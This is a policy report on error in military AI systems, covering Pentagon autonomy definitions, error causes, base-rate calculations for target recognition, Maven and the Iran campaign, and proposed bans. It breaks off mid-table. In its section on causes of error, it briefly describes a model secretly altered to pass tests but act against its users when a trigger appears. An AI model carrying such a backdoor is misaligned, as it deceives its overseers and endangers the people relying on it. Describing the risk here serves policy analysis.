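# Policy options for limiting AI error in military systems while keeping their operational value

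## What military AI systems do and how they go wrong

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use to guide weapons, search surveillance data and plan operations. Much of it now uses machine learning, in which developers train a model on many examples, such as photographs of tanks and tractors, until it can label new ones. These models make mistakes, which in war can kill the wrong people, let a real threat through or escalate a crisis. Most ways of preventing these mistakes take time, require staff or limit how widely the system can be used.

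*AI error* means any output that is wrong for the task, whatever the cause. For example, if an enemy builds a convincing dummy missile launcher and the software labels it a launcher, that label is an error even though the software may have worked exactly as its developers intended. *Operational value* is what a system adds to a military task, such as speed or the ability to work with fewer people.

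Military AI systems differ in their inputs and outputs. A weapon with AI on board uses readings from its own sensors to steer, and sometimes to decide whether to strike. A surveillance tool uses images, radar returns or intercepted signals to label objects, for example marking an object at a particular location as a probable launcher. A command system combines reports from many places, often including those labels, into a ranked list of targets or a proposed plan. Because the output of one system is often the input of the next, a wrong label from a surveillance tool can lead to a strike on the wrong vehicle.

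### Weapons that pick or follow targets

The most widely cited definitions come from Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapon systems, which dates from 2012 and which the Pentagon revised in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered another update within 90 days, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Defining Autonomy*. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December, so the 2023 wording is still the one to use. Its categories depend on the human operator's role in choosing targets and hardly at all on how sophisticated the machine is, a point the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) stresses.

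An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. "Select" here means identifying the individual target, or the specific group of targets, to attack. A clear example is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, which is a cross between a drone and a missile that circles over an area until it finds something to hit. *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025), a brochure from its manufacturer, IAI, describes a "fully autonomous" weapon that searches for, identifies and destroys enemy radars. According to IAI, crews can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location, in which case nobody has chosen a particular radar at launch.

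An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operators can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Phalanx gun, which defends warships at close range, counts as one when a crew member is watching it and can hold its fire. According to the U.S. Navy, the gun automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages incoming missiles. *Last line of defense*, a web page from the manufacturer, RTX, says newer versions add control stations where operators can track and identify targets by eye before the gun engages.

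A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected, but it may still do a great deal by itself after that. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600, another loitering munition, flew mostly under an operator's control but could keep chasing a selected target after losing the data link, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis in the online law and policy journal Just Security.

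The classification therefore depends on what counts as selecting a target. A "specific target group" is a discrete set, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, and the Department of Defense excludes a general class or type of vehicle. An operator who sends a weapon after "that column on the ridge" has selected a target, but one who sends Harpy after "enemy radars" has only named a class, so Harpy counts as autonomous. The phrase "fire and forget" doesn't distinguish autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, because IAI applies it to Harpy and the Department applies it to homing missiles that it counts as semi-autonomous. Those missiles qualify as semi-autonomous only if crews use tactics that make it likely that only the chosen targets are in view when the missile's seeker switches on.

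The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can be unclear in practice. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. It is unclear under the directive whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Policy can also change a weapon's category without any change to its hardware. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly complete a whole mission on their own, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on each target, which makes them semi-autonomous in use. A 2021 United Nations report described the use of the Turkish Kargu-2 in Libya against convoys and retreating troops without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the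 weapon had acted autonomously, but its manufacturer, STM, rejects that interpretation.

People who disagree about whether autonomous weapons exist are often using different definitions. CSIS holds that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", and that Russia has come closest with its V2U drone. CSIS uses the term for a machine that receives a goal, plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds the target and chooses how to strike it. The directive's definition requires much less, and Harpy has met it since about 1990.

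### Surveillance tools, and the two ways they can be wrong

Surveillance tools find and identify things in more data than people could look through. CSIS reports that automatic target recognition is already routine in Ukraine, and the country's battlefield software, Delta, includes AI analysis of live drone video. These tools do not fire weapons themselves. Directive 3000.09 does not cover unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons, so the reviews it requires for some autonomous weapons do not apply to them.

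A tool that flags objects can raise a *false alarm* by flagging something that is not a target or threat, or commit a *miss* by failing to flag something that is. A false alarm wastes an analyst's time or, if nobody catches it, puts a civilian vehicle on a target list, while a miss leaves a working weapon in enemy hands. How often each error occurs depends partly on the *base rate*, the share of the things examined that are what the system is meant to detect.

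An example with invented figures illustrates these terms here and in later sections. Suppose an army has an image-recognition tool that examines 10,000 vehicles a day in drone and satellite pictures. Of those vehicles, 100 are missile launchers and the rest are trucks, buses and farm machinery. The tool flags 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 2% of the other vehicles.

The 90% is a share of the launchers, and the 2% is a share of everything that is not a launcher. Neither is the share of flags that are correct, which an analyst looking at a flagged truck would most like to know. Calculating that share also requires the base rate, here 100 launchers in 10,000 vehicles.

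### Command systems that rank targets and propose plans

A *decision-support system* is software that analyses information and recommends targets or plans to people, who then decide. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a hypothetical case. Analysts ask the system to find and rank targets in an area. It combines intercepted enemy communications, satellite images of hidden vehicles, and civilians' social media posts about unusual military movement. It then produces a ranked list with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of likely civilian harm for each target. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it, and the system pairs aircraft with munitions. When the analyst learns that the target is about to move, they ask for options that use only forces already in the area. The system offers one, with a warning that the available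 munition has a larger blast radius. The analyst, the commander and a military lawyer weigh the risk of letting the target escape against the added danger to civilians.

In that story people make every decision, but software assembles the options and estimates the harm. People do not consider a target that the system never listed. For this reason Rosen and Anderson-Samways reject the assumption that a system that makes recommendations leaves human judgment intact.

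Real systems cover parts of this sequence. Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in Donbas. According to CSIS, it now takes in data from reconnaissance drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors, electronic-warfare equipment and civilians who report through chatbots, and gives units a shared picture of the battlefield, including whose drone is where. The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon made a formal, permanently funded programme in March 2026. Its designers built it for intelligence and targeting, and CSIS doubts that it can easily be extended to plan missions and direct thousands of drones. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists Israel's Lavender as deployed and China's ChatBIT as demonstrated, based on public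 data from 2019 to 2024.

Some command systems now include language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text. These models can answer questions, summarise and draft plans, but they sometimes invent facts. The AI company Anthropic has said that US national security agencies use its models for intelligence analysis and operational planning, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). As of April 2026, the Pentagon was not publicly known to run such a model inside an autonomous weapon.

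Decision-support systems also fall outside Directive 3000.09, and three quite different proposals would bring software under closer oversight. CSIS would extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to any software that can select and engage targets without further human action. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want rules for software that only recommends. The CSIS definition, read literally, would not cover the system in their hypothetical case, because a person still approves each strike. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would drop autonomy as the main test and apply extra oversight to any system that depends on machine learning and contributes to decisions about lethal force, whether or not a human is in charge.

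Their proposal best fits the sources of error. Harpy is fully autonomous, but it uses fairly simple rules to home in on radar emissions, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues count it among the older weapons that behave predictably. A target-ranking program may be far harder to predict, even though it is not autonomous at all. A system's autonomy affects whether anyone can catch an error in time, but it is a poor guide to how often errors occur.

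### Five causes of error

The Department of Defense lists many things that can make a weapon fail, including coding mistakes, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". Grouping the causes by what would fix them is more useful for policy and gives five groups. These apply to surveillance and command software as much as to weapons.

Machine learning models can fail in unfamiliar conditions because they learn whatever patterns in their training examples help them tell one thing from another, and those patterns may not hold elsewhere. In an example from Simmons-Edler and colleagues, a targeting model that learned from forest scenes misidentifies vehicles in the desert. Engineers call this brittleness, and changes that a person would think irrelevant can trigger it. Good training data only partly protects against it. If developers train a model on landscapes from all over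 the world but then test and adjust it only in temperate Europe, it may become better suited to Europe and less accurate in the tropics, and the test results would not show the problem.

Wrong or outdated data can cause a sound model to produce bad results. Suppose a targeting database still lists a building as a barracks a year after the soldiers left and a school moved in, and the command system ranks it as a target. A better model would make the same recommendation until someone corrected the record.

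Unlike chance errors, enemy deception comes from an opponent who looks for weak spots and adapts when a trick stops working. An army that knows about image-recognition tools can park plywood launchers in the open and hide the real ones under netting. It could also feed false readings to sensors or, much earlier, tamper with a model's training data. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also describe the possibility that someone could alter a model to behave normally in tests but act against its users when a particular trigger appears. Research suggests such hidden behaviour can survive standard safety measures.

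A system with a badly specified objective can meet that objective and still serve the commander poorly. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a system that learns to prioritize low-value targets because they are easy to confirm. They also imagine developers rewarding a system for advice that agrees with existing doctrine, which may then serve poorly against an enemy who fights irregularly. In both cases the software works as designed, so a search for faults would find none.

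The last cause is that operators misunderstand the system. An operator may believe an air-defence weapon is waiting for approval when it is already set to fire by itself. The Department of Defense requires controls that show clearly which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. Operators may also misplace their trust in the system, for example through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

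Several causes can combine to produce a failure. In the desert vehicles example, disaster follows only if the commander also defers to the software. The examples above are scenarios, not incident reports. Rosen and Anderson-Samways say that researchers have observed the technical failures on their list in experiments with the most advanced AI models, and that these failures could plausibly affect military systems. This is good reason to guard against them, but it doesn't show how often they happen in the field.

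### What the systems are good for

The Pentagon's definition of failure contains an unusually frank passage about the other side of the ledger. Minimising failures, for the Department of Defense, means bringing unintended engagements down to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. An army could get the risk to zero by never engaging anything, and the department says outright that this is not the goal. Operational value takes five forms:

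- Speed. Phalanx faces missiles that have already got past a ship's other defences, and it goes from detection to firing automatically.
- Coverage. Delta brings drone, satellite, acoustic and civilian reports together in one picture, which no unit could assemble from its own sensors.
- Accuracy. A homing munition can follow the vehicle that an operator chose, even if it drives off. The US government argued in a 2018 paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, that automated targeting functions can let weapons strike "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". The passage is a claim about what the technology can do, without a measured error rate.
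- Fewer people needed. A strike with one small piloted drone in Ukraine typically takes three to six people, by the count of CSIS. Anduril advertises teams of drones under a single operator.
- Work without a radio link. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight paths even after losing the signal, according to Just Security.

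Several of these benefits come from removing a step where a person might have noticed an error. Phalanx is fast because nobody has to approve each shot, and one operator in charge of many drones has less attention for each. If a drone can complete its attack after jamming cuts the link, the operator can't call it off on realizing too late that the target is a bus.

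## Deciding how much error to accept

No setting of a recognition tool removes both false alarms and misses, so an army that fields one must decide how many of each to accept. That decision comes before testing, supervision and contracts, because each needs a target figure. It takes four steps: choosing what to compare the system with, turning its error rates into daily counts, estimating the harm from each kind of error and from delay, and picking a setting.

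### Comparing the system with people

The useful standard is the *human baseline*, the error rate of trained people doing the same task under the same conditions. Pierson (2026) writes in *Sensing the Threat* that American intelligence agencies often hold AI to a higher standard than their own analysts, expecting it to be accurate, explainable and resistant to enemy manipulation all at once. Pierson, who used to direct analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite and aerial pictures for the US government, attributes this to accountability. Analysts answer personally for judgments that may lead to a strike, so they prefer to check by hand. But if an army rejects a tool that makes fewer errors than its analysts, it ends up with more errors.

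Machines are plainly better than people at some tasks. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 catapult launches from aircraft carriers. The Navy tells pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during launch because the flight computer sets the climb angle more reliably than they can and a manual correction makes a crash more likely.

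Surveillance is harder to judge, because the alternative to the tool is often that nobody looks. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Suppose the army with the invented image-recognition tool has enough analysts to examine 1,000 of the 10,000 vehicles a day, chosen at random. Even if the analysts never made a mistake, they would find only about 10 of the 100 launchers, while the tool finds 90. A good analyst might still be more accurate than the tool on any one picture. Pierson similarly describes Chinese surveillance of the South China Sea as gaining its advantage much more from watching all the time and noticing changes than from classifying every vessel correctly.

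Analysts and software also have to be compared in the conditions where the software will be used. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) examines how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises. Soldiers noticed that the recognition software got worse when the weather changed, so they would have learned little about its performance on cloudy days by comparing it with analysts only on clear days.

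### Turning error rates into daily counts

The hypothetical tool flags 90% of the 100 launchers each day, finding 90 and missing 10. It also flags 2% of the other 9,900 vehicles, which adds 198 false alarms. Analysts therefore receive 288 flags a day, and only about 31% of them are correct.

The same sum works for any tool. Let *s* be the share of real targets that it flags, *f* the share of everything else that it wrongly flags, and *b* the base rate. Then

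$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Here *s* is 0.9, *f* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.01. The result looks poor despite the tool's respectable error rates because the 2% applies to 99 times as many vehicles as the 90% does. If the enemy withdrew all but 10 of the launchers, the same software would raise 9 correct flags and about 200 false ones, so roughly 4% would be right. A ministry therefore can't assume that the share of correct flags measured on an exercise range full of targets will hold on a border where targets are rare.

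Overall accuracy, the share of all vehicles that the tool labels correctly, is an even worse guide. The tool gets 9,792 of the 10,000 right, or about 98%. Software that never flagged anything would be useless, yet it would get 9,900 right, or 99%.

An error rate that sounds acceptable can also look very different as a number of people. According to a +972 Magazine investigation cited in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), Israel's Lavender system flagged about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and officers put its error rate at about 10%. If those figures are right, the system wrongly flagged about 3,700 people. The Israeli military disputes aspects of the investigation.

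### Setting the costs and choosing a threshold

Recognition software usually gives each object a score and flags those that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold removes false alarms but also loses real targets. Suppose that a stricter setting of the tool finds 80% of the launchers and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other vehicles:

| Per day | Original setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
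| Launchers flagged | 90 | 80 |
| Launchers missed | 10 | 20 |
| False alarms | 198 | about 50 |
| Share of flags that are right | 31% | 62% |

The stricter setting misses 10 more launchers but avoids about 149 false alarms, so it is better unless a miss is more than about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. This threshold also depends on the base rate. With only 10 launchers in the area, the stricter setting would miss one more launcher and avoid about 150 false alarms, so the original setting would be better only if a miss were more than about 150 times as harmful as a false alarm.

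The harm a false alarm does depends on what happens after the flag. If an analyst spends five minutes checking each flag, a false alarm wastes five minutes. A missed launcher that goes on to fire at a city does far more than 15 times as much harm, so in that case the army should keep the original setting. *Raven Sentry*, an article on an American tool of that name used in Afghanistan, describes a similar use. The software predicted which areas were at risk of insurgent attack, and analysts then looked at those areas more closely, so a wrong prediction mostly wasted their attention.

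If a flag leads to a strike with little checking, a false alarm may mean hitting a bus full of people. Few commanders would say that one missed launcher is worse than 15 such false alarms, so they should at least want the stricter setting. Even then, 38% of the flags are wrong. American targeting doctrine, as Kane and Chaudhry summarise it, calls for positive identification, an estimate of civilian harm and a legal review before a commander approves a strike. A flag from this tool is a reason to look more closely, but it falls far short of positive identification.

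An army may therefore want to run the same model at two settings, a loose one for flagging objects for analysts and a strict one for anything that could inform a target list. Pierson similarly distinguishes analysis, where it is often enough to know that an object is a tank or a truck, from targeting, which may require telling a T-72 tank from a T-90. Telling the two tanks apart takes better training data and more frequent updates.

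The original setting finds more launchers than the stricter one only if analysts have time to open enough of the flags. At five minutes a flag, the original setting creates 24 hours of work a day and the stricter one about 11. An army with only 12 analyst-hours a day would get through half the flags at the original setting. If analysts opened them in random order, they would reach about 45 launchers. At the stricter setting, they would open every flag and reach all 80 flagged launchers.

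How much weight to give each kind of error remains a judgment about lives and military advantage, and some people object to weighing civilian deaths this way at all. But every threshold implies a relative weight for the two errors, even if nobody has written it down. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends that the Pentagon standardise AI safety thresholds for procurement. A standard method for setting thresholds would be useful, but a single number would be too strict for some uses and dangerously loose for others, because the base rate and the harm from each error vary by mission.

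### The evidence from Maven

Very few real figures of this kind are public. Kane and Chaudhry report the best known, from evaluations by the 18th Airborne Corps in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. No newer accuracy figure is public. CSIS says that the system's performance has by all accounts improved "dramatically" since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but gives no percentage. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Maven's image recognition in 2023, advertises "high accuracy" in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. Image recognition has advanced quickly, and the gap between Maven and human analysts may well have closed, but Kane and Chaudhry complain that nobody outside the programme can tell whether it has closed, widened or reversed.

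The 60% figure is also hard to use in the calculation above because it does not distinguish between misses, false alarms, and cases where the software found a vehicle but got its type wrong. It also leaves out the pictures that analysts never had time to open. The figure is decent evidence that in 2024 a trained person looking at the same image did better than the software, but weak evidence about whether a unit with Maven found more real targets than a unit without it.

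The staffing claim is more impressive but is even weaker evidence about error. Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many people regard as the most efficient in American history. The corps used roughly 20 people, while the older cell had more than 2,000. Probasco based this account on interviews with members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and on watching one exercise. The comparison is between an exercise and a war, and the two headcounts may not cover the same jobs. It also measures only efficiency, not how often each cell chose the wrong target.

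Other figures have the same limitation. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said that in an exercise one targeting cell had cut the time from detection to engagement from hours to minutes, according to Breaking Defense (2025). He also said that the software had helped analysts sort through 40% more imagery in a year, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says*. Probasco writes that Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. At that rate, each person in a cell of 20 who did nothing else would have 72 seconds per decision.

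### The pace of Operation Epic Fury

The largest test of this speed so far is Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. Kane and Chaudhry say that Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly that many targets. They say the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 Iraq war.

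The pace of strikes peaked on the first day. The total was a little over 1,250 targets after 48 hours, according to WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) lists about 6,000 after 13 days, and a later edition lists more than 11,000 after 29 days. IANS's *13,000 strikes, 13 US troops killed in war with Iran* (2026) reports that the total had passed 13,000 when the Pentagon gave its count on April 8. That averages about 340 a day over the 38-day campaign.

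These numbers are far below the capacity that officials claim for Maven. According to *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026), an NGA official said that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that adding language models had raised it to 5,000. GZERO Media (2026), drawing on Manson, describes the same figures as targets the system can *process*. That reading fits the Iranian campaign better, because aircraft, munitions and crews also limit how many targets a force can hit.

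Software deserves only part of the credit for the opening day. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it the culmination of "months and in some cases years of deliberate planning" against that set of targets, so much of the target list probably existed before the war. The Conversation's *US military leans into AI for attack on Iran* likewise attributes the pace to decades of investment and skilled people as well as to AI. Fast target-finding matters most for targets that appear during the fighting. More than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets did so, according to LatestLY's *US Iran war over 13000 targets struck in Operation Epic Fury*, or a little over 100 a day.

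It is unknown how many of the 13,000 were the right targets. Kane and Chaudhry say that no one inside or outside the programme can tell how many of Maven's identifications in the campaign were correct. Two days after the campaign began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called it the "most-precise aerial operation in history" in the briefing *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). But a bomb can land exactly where its crew aimed and still destroy a building that somebody misidentified.

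### Is speed worth the errors?

In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said that moving too slowly endangers the country more than "imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system does what its users intend (Department of War, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*). He added that the department would treat obstacles in testing and contracting as operational risks. A later strategy for warships and Marine Corps units repeats the trade-off, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

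The argument for this is serious. In the running example, each day without the tool, analysts see 10 launchers when they could have seen 90. Pierson imagines Chinese forces spotting troop movements across a whole theatre in near-real time while American commanders wait for one human review after another. Manson describes a further reason. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Project Maven in its early years, pushed minimally tested systems into live wars because he thought only real use would improve them and teach soldiers when to trust them.

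But the calculation that favours speed depends on the 90% and 2% figures, which come from testing. Without testing, nobody can say whether the tool finds 90 launchers or 40, or how many buses it wrongly flags. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the Pentagon now measures success by the rate of adoption and not by reliability. That is slightly unfair, because the strategy that Hegseth signed, Department of War (2026), also orders measures of "mission impact". But the strategy sets no measure of false alarms or misses. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of ten officials developing military AI projects said their teams had identified risks in operational use, in a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Cukor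 himself later told Manson that the military should make sure it knows the technology's flaws while using it.

Kane and Chaudhry argue that speed and reliability do not compete. In their view, operators learn not to trust a model whose failures nobody has mapped and then bypass it in the field, so a rushed system arrives early but adds little. They say a model that has never shown its accuracy against analysts "has no business in a targeting cell", so they would speed up the security paperwork but keep the accuracy test.

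They offer no count of how often operators bypass a system. Pierson disagrees with them about priorities and thinks recommendations should not begin with governance, but describes the same behaviour, in which organisations without good grounds for confidence in a system go back to reviewing images by hand. The invented tool shows how this could happen. More than two flags in three are wrong at the original setting, and an analyst who stops opening them finds no launchers.

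Operators can also trust a system too much. Kane and Chaudhry's main historical case is the Patriot air-defence system, whose batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew. The batteries ran in a largely automatic mode, which had led their crews to trust the output. Policymakers therefore cannot rely on distrust to keep a bad system out of use, because operators will sometimes ignore its output and sometimes follow it with disastrous results. Knowing the error rate helps with both excessive trust and bypassing, which is a better reason to measure it than bypassing alone.

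A third group thinks the choice between speed and accuracy will disappear because machines will make fewer mistakes than people. Cukor told Manson that humans in war are inefficient and get tired, and that he wanted AI to reduce the accidental killing of civilians, allies and American troops. Kahn's catapult launch shows that machines can make fewer mistakes, but it is a narrow task under conditions that engineers know well, with no enemy trying to fool the computer. The only public comparison for recognising objects on a battlefield is the one from 2024, in which human analysts did better than the AI.

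Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, reply that there is no evidence that AI targeting is reducing civilian casualties, and that the available evidence suggests the opposite. Kane and Chaudhry interpret one of the paper's cases, the school strike in Minab, differently. Küsters and Conradie's stronger point is that a more accurate force can make more mistakes if it attacks more targets. A force that attacks 100 targets a day and gets 10% wrong makes 10 mistakes, while one that attacks 5,000 and gets 1% wrong makes 50. If the number of targets in a war is fixed, as supporters of AI can argue, a faster and more accurate force makes fewer mistakes overall and finishes sooner. But if commanders add less important targets because targets have become easier to find, the total number of mistakes can still grow.

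Even when a machine makes fewer errors on average than people do, every copy of it has the same flaws, which is less true of a group of people. If two analysts each miss 10% of launchers and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 1%. Two copies of the same model looking at the same pictures miss the same 10%, so the second copy adds nothing. An enemy who discovers which netting hides one launcher from the software can hide every launcher wherever the army uses it, and a 90% success rate quickly drops towards zero. The Patriot missile system is the closest historical example. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, found that when the system's assumptions stopped holding, its operators had no way to question the sensor data.

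Analysts who went through the same training or use the same outdated database will also make some of the same mistakes, but their errors usually vary more than a single model's. An army that replaces many analysts with one model should therefore consider how many launchers it would miss on the model's worst day, not only on an average one. It may reasonably keep some analysts looking at pictures without the tool, even if they do worse on average. Developers can, however, correct a software flaw in every copy at once. That is roughly what happened with the weather problem at the 18th Airborne Corps, where developers improved the algorithm after soldiers noticed that it was performing worse.

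## Ruling out some uses and confining others

Even a well-chosen threshold leaves some errors, and in some uses a single error would do too much harm. A government can ban those uses. It can also confine a weapon to places and times where it will meet few things it could wrongly attack. Both approaches reduce harm without improving the software, so they help protect against a system that performs worse in war than it did in tests. However, they also prevent correct strikes.

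### Banning a use outright

Nuclear launch is the easiest case for a ban. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the US defence bill for fiscal 2027 that would prohibit AI in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", as Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The ban would rule out a launch that no person decided on, which would be far worse than any delay the software could prevent. The country would give up the ability to retaliate automatically if nobody were left to give the order.

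A launch ban does not cover the software that informs the decision. Real nuclear attacks are so rare that nearly every alarm from an imperfect warning system would be false, for the same reason the hypothetical image-recognition tool did badly when launchers became scarce. A president who believed a false alarm could order a launch even if no software made the decision. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, a bill before the U.S. Senate, comes closest to addressing this problem. It would forbid using AI to remove a human from the chain of decisions "critical to informing and executing" the president's choices, including starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons. That would keep a person between the warning software and the president, but that person might also believe a false alarm.

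Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, also before the U.S. Senate, would ban AI from selecting nuclear targets as well as from carrying out a launch or detonation. The committee left targeting out of its draft. A targeting error can remain in a war plan for years, for example if a hospital now occupies a former command bunker, and the person who orders the strike may not have time to notice it. Software could also help planners find such outdated entries, but it is unclear whether the bill would allow this.

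The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. It argued for the ban in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The CCW (Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons) is a treaty that restricts particular weapons. The ban would cover any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and any whose target profile, the description it compares with its sensor readings, represents a person.

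The main reason for banning autonomous weapons that target people is that a soldier's appearance doesn't reliably show whether it is lawful to attack them. A soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender wears the same uniform as one who is fighting. The ICRC finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which these weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks. It also thinks that police forces might adopt them, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort, and that armed groups might acquire or modify them. An army that accepted the ban would give up drones that can find and attack infantry after jamming has cut the drones' radio links. It could still attack soldiers with weapons that an operator aims and use autonomous weapons against tanks, even though tanks have crews.

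A still broader ban would cover most autonomous weapons. The UN Secretary-General has repeatedly called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control, according to a March 2026 United Nations transcript. Gillibrand's bill would stop the Pentagon from developing, buying, fielding or using any autonomous weapon outside a short list of exceptions. Harpy, which searches for enemy radars by itself, would not qualify for an exception. Semi-autonomous weapons would qualify only if they have no mode intended for autonomous operation. This condition could affect Anduril's Altius drones, which are semi-autonomous only because of how operators use them.

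The United States would mostly give up future weapons. Just Security interprets current Pentagon policy as not authorising any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and says it knows of no reports that the military has deployed one. But some projects could produce one, such as Project Whiplash, which is developing autonomous armed jet skis. Russia may already have deployed one. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia's V2U drone, deployed in February 2025, can select and attack targets where jamming makes radio control impossible.

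Gillibrand's bill would allow exceptions. The Pentagon could ask Congress to authorise a particular weapon, and would have to explain why a semi-autonomous one couldn't do the job. Congress would then have to pass a joint resolution naming the weapon and its mission, and the authorisation would expire after three years.

A ban does not guarantee fewer mistakes overall, because the army may do the same job in a worse way. If it replaces an autonomous weapon with an artillery barrage across the same field, more civilians may die. The committee's draft largely follows U.S. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which allows for this possibility. The bill would exempt a weapon that no operator continuously watches if the defence secretary finds it "safer and more reliable" than supervised alternatives and no congressional defence committee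 objects within 30 days. This is the right comparison, but it depends on accurate error rates.

### Limiting targets, place, time and number of attacks

Many proposals would allow some autonomous weapons but restrict their use. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, prohibits the use of weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, and of weapons whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. It recommends that states limit which types of target a weapon can attack by itself, how many attacks it can make, and over what area and for how long it can operate. It also recommends that a weapon be unable to change its mission significantly without a person's involvement, including by learning during use, and that operators be able to deactivate it in time or rely on it to disable itself.

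The prohibitions are firm but mostly restate existing law, while the limits are things that states "should" do. The draft also recommended keeping weapons within a defined perimeter and restricting them to "military objects". By July 2026 the restriction on targets was gone, which the ICRC regretted, but the prohibition on unpredictable effects remained. The group adopted its final version by consensus on September 4. According to a transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a conference in November gave no mandate to negotiate a treaty because the United States and Russia opposed it.

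The ICRC wants states to limit autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. Other things become lawful targets only because of how an enemy uses them, where they are or what the enemy plans to do with them. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to carrying passengers. A weapon launched while the soldiers were aboard could arrive after they had left. The restriction mostly prevents errors caused by outdated information, since a tank's status as a military objective rarely changes during a drone's flight. It does much less to prevent errors such as a recognition model mistaking a tractor for a tank.

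Limits on time and place reduce that kind of error too, because they reduce the number of tractors that the weapon sees. Suppose an invented loitering weapon searches a stretch of road for missile launchers. It passes 40 civilian vehicles an hour and wrongly attacks 0.5% of them. If *r* is the number of civilian vehicles it passes in an hour, *t* the hours it searches and *p* the share that it wrongly attacks, then

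$$\text{expected wrong attacks} = r\,t\,p$$

| Search | Civilian vehicles passed | Expected wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|
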